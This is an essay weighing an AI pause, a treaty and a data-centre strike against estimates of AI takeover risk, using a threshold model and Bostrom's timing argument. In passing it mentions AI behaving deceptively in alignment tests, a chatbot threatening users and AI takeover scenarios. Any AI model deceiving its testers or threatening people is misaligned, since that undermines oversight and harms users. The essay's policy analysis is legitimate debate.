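Ehrlich studied butterflies, and his warnings concerned something outside his own work. In 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years, according to Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Such warnings deserve more weight than Ehrlich's because they invite regulation of the speakers' own employer, although they also serve its interests by advertising how powerful its product is.

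Ehrlich claimed expert support too. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) quotes a 2023 post in which he cited other scientists' reviews of his work and wrote, "If I'm always wrong so is science". Geneticists and engineers also supported earlier mistakes. AI developers know a great deal about how fast their models are improving, but much less about whether a treaty would hold. Newport rejects even the claim that they understand the pace of progress, and thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. He may be right, but people who expected slow progress have forecast poorly over the past two years.

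### Who has to bear the remedy

Unlike past remedies, which mostly fell on people with no say in them, such as asylum inmates and Indian villagers, a pause in AI development would fall first on some of the richest companies in the world, which have lawyers and lobbyists. Ehrlich could not have made this argument for sterilization in India.

Bombing a data centre would kill whoever was inside. Even a pause would have victims with little influence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain if superintelligence arrives early and goes well. The same complaint applies to building superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before it is built, and in *Full speed ahead!* he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

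### The four claims for AI

The evidence that AI will keep improving is strong, as METR's recent estimate and the many forecasts that proved too slow suggest. The evidence was already against Ehrlich's forecast when his book appeared, because Indian harvests were rising. Whether skill at AI research would carry over to everything else is less clear.

The evidence for catastrophic harm is much weaker. OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests, and Shermer accepts that AI is making hackers more effective. He cites an October 2026 case in which people used AI tools to break into the European Commission's personnel systems. These events show that AI can misbehave and help criminals, but not that it could take control of the world.

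Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offers parables instead of evidence. They argue that a theory with no testable predictions about today's AI is in practice unfalsifiable. The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but the complaint is fair. Defenders of the book reply that optimists have the same problem. Someone who expects AI to keep getting more capable without disaster will predict the same events as a pessimist until very late. Deceptive behaviour by AI in tests is some evidence for the pessimists' view, unless it becomes rarer as developers learn to correct it.

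Nobody has tested the claim that a halt would work. The brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is little evidence of whether the United States and China could monitor each other for years. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause that came too early might also make people unwilling to accept a later one that mattered more.

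The claim that nothing milder would do has the least support, because governments have barely tried milder measures.

### A pause, a treaty and a strike

Adding e, the chance that the measure works, extends the threshold model to these proposals. As before, C is the cost, L is the harm and d is the delay loss. Acting now is better than waiting a year when the probability of the harm is above C/(C + edL). Here L is 100, the harm from an AI takeover that kills everyone.

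These estimates of harm use a scale on which an AI takeover counts as 100. They assume the view most favourable to AI, that a successful superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive, so a one-year pause would do about 1 point of harm once other losses are included. A 20-year treaty would do about 15 points of harm in lost lives and perhaps 5 more in lost freedom and in a bureaucracy that is hard to close. A strike with a 10% chance of starting a war half as bad as a takeover would do 5 points of harm. The chances of success are guesses.

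| Measure | Cost | Chance it works | Probability needed if d is 0.02 | If d is 0.2 | If d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause by everyone | 1 | 25% | 67% | 17% | 7% |
| Treaty lasting 20 years | 20 | 50% | 95% | 67% | 44% |
| Strike on a data centre | 5 | 10% | 96% | 71% | 50% |

Paul Christiano estimates the takeover risk at around 10% in the next year and close to 50% within three, so about a fifth of the danger falls in the first year and d is at least 0.2. On these figures he should support a pause, as he does, but should support a treaty only if d is above 0.4. For someone who also put the total risk at 50% but spread it evenly over 50 years, d would be 0.02, and they should wait before supporting even a pause. For anyone who puts the total risk between 17% and 67%, the choice between pausing now and waiting depends on which of these two values of d is right.

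Whether drastic action is justified still depends on the probability of extinction. At the 10% that many experts give, a pause is justified only if d is above 0.36. Yudkowsky's near-certainty would justify a treaty at almost any delay loss. In every column, a strike is justified only if the probability is at least 50%, and no probability would justify a strike that had a 20% chance of starting the war.

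The delay loss includes both the chance of disaster during the year and the added difficulty of enforcing a ban that starts later, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a forbidden project needs. But Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the dangerous system, which is a reason to delay the pause until then. The table assumes that a year of waiting would settle the question. If waiting would reveal nothing, the thresholds fall to 4% for the pause, 40% for the treaty and 50% for the strike.

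### The cost of delay to people now alive

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because 170,000 people die every day without it. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building superintelligence immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

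That figure compares building it now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. By his formula, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about nine years. If the risk halves each year, the justified wait is four years. A 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies no wait.

The formula overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a death rate of one person in 40 per year, but the actual rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about one in 130, because most people alive are young. At the actual rate, the wait in the last example rises from zero to nearly five years.

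Bostrom explicitly counts only people who already exist. Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. The choice of whom to count makes an enormous difference to how much risk seems acceptable. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looked at what would be best for humanity over the long run and was surprised that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, though that is still far below 97%.

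A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper's calculation as if it settled policy. Bostrom replies that it may be one part of a more complex view. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full use. He prefers that a leading company pause and give up some of its lead, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. An international ban has no such limit and could become permanent.

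### Whether to wait for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restrictions, oppose acting on speculative estimates of the risk. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Resilience measures such as better defences against hackers are useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, though they would help much less against an AI that was already in control.

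Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote that passage and warn that demanding evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the industry used such arguments for decades. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

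Casper and colleagues separate rules on how developers work from rules on what they may do with their AI. They propose 15 measures of the first kind, including registering advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one. The paper calls the drawbacks of registration practically negligible. This understates the paperwork, but a legislature could repeal a registration requirement without leaving lasting damage.

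They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to wait before adopting rules of the second kind. A pause, a treaty and a strike all go well beyond reporting, so the paper does not make the case for any of them. It therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to. Someone who wants to wait for evidence before a drastic step should want the reporting rules most of all, because people will learn little from a year of waiting if companies keep the results to themselves.

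### Naming a date in advance

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past estimates of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, DeGeurin (2026) revisited the forecast in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The date was partly a joke, but the formula also gave populations for earlier years, so readers could see before 2026 that it was wrong. It predicted 6.9 billion people for 2000 and 27 billion for 2020, when the actual numbers were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion.

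Some people who worry about AI have similarly proposed that those among them who expect disaster in 2027 should agree to relax in 2028 if it hasn't come. Others objected that 2028 is the wrong year. Many people with fairly short timelines expect the decisive developments between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would be little evidence against their views. One suggested watching for the point, perhaps around 2030, when companies can no longer increase computing power simply by spending more. If AI has not transformed the world by then, progress will probably slow.

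Bostrom suggests committing to a rule instead of a date. In one of his models, developers test a finished system repeatedly, launch it early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. Five passes in a row would not reliably distinguish a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe from one with a 20% risk, because the first would pass all five tests 59% of the time and the second 33% of the time. The rule also works only if the people in charge act on bad results.

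If no AI disaster happens by the end of 2028, some policies should change even if few people change their minds about the risk. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI will eventually cause a disaster and gives a 50% chance that it will happen in 2027 or 2028. If those two years pass safely, the forecaster should still be 80% sure. But if the remaining risk is spread evenly over the next 20 years, the delay loss from waiting one year drops from about 0.28 to 0.05, and the probability needed to justify the 20-year treaty rises from 59% to 89%. The forecaster should therefore support the treaty now and oppose it in 2029.
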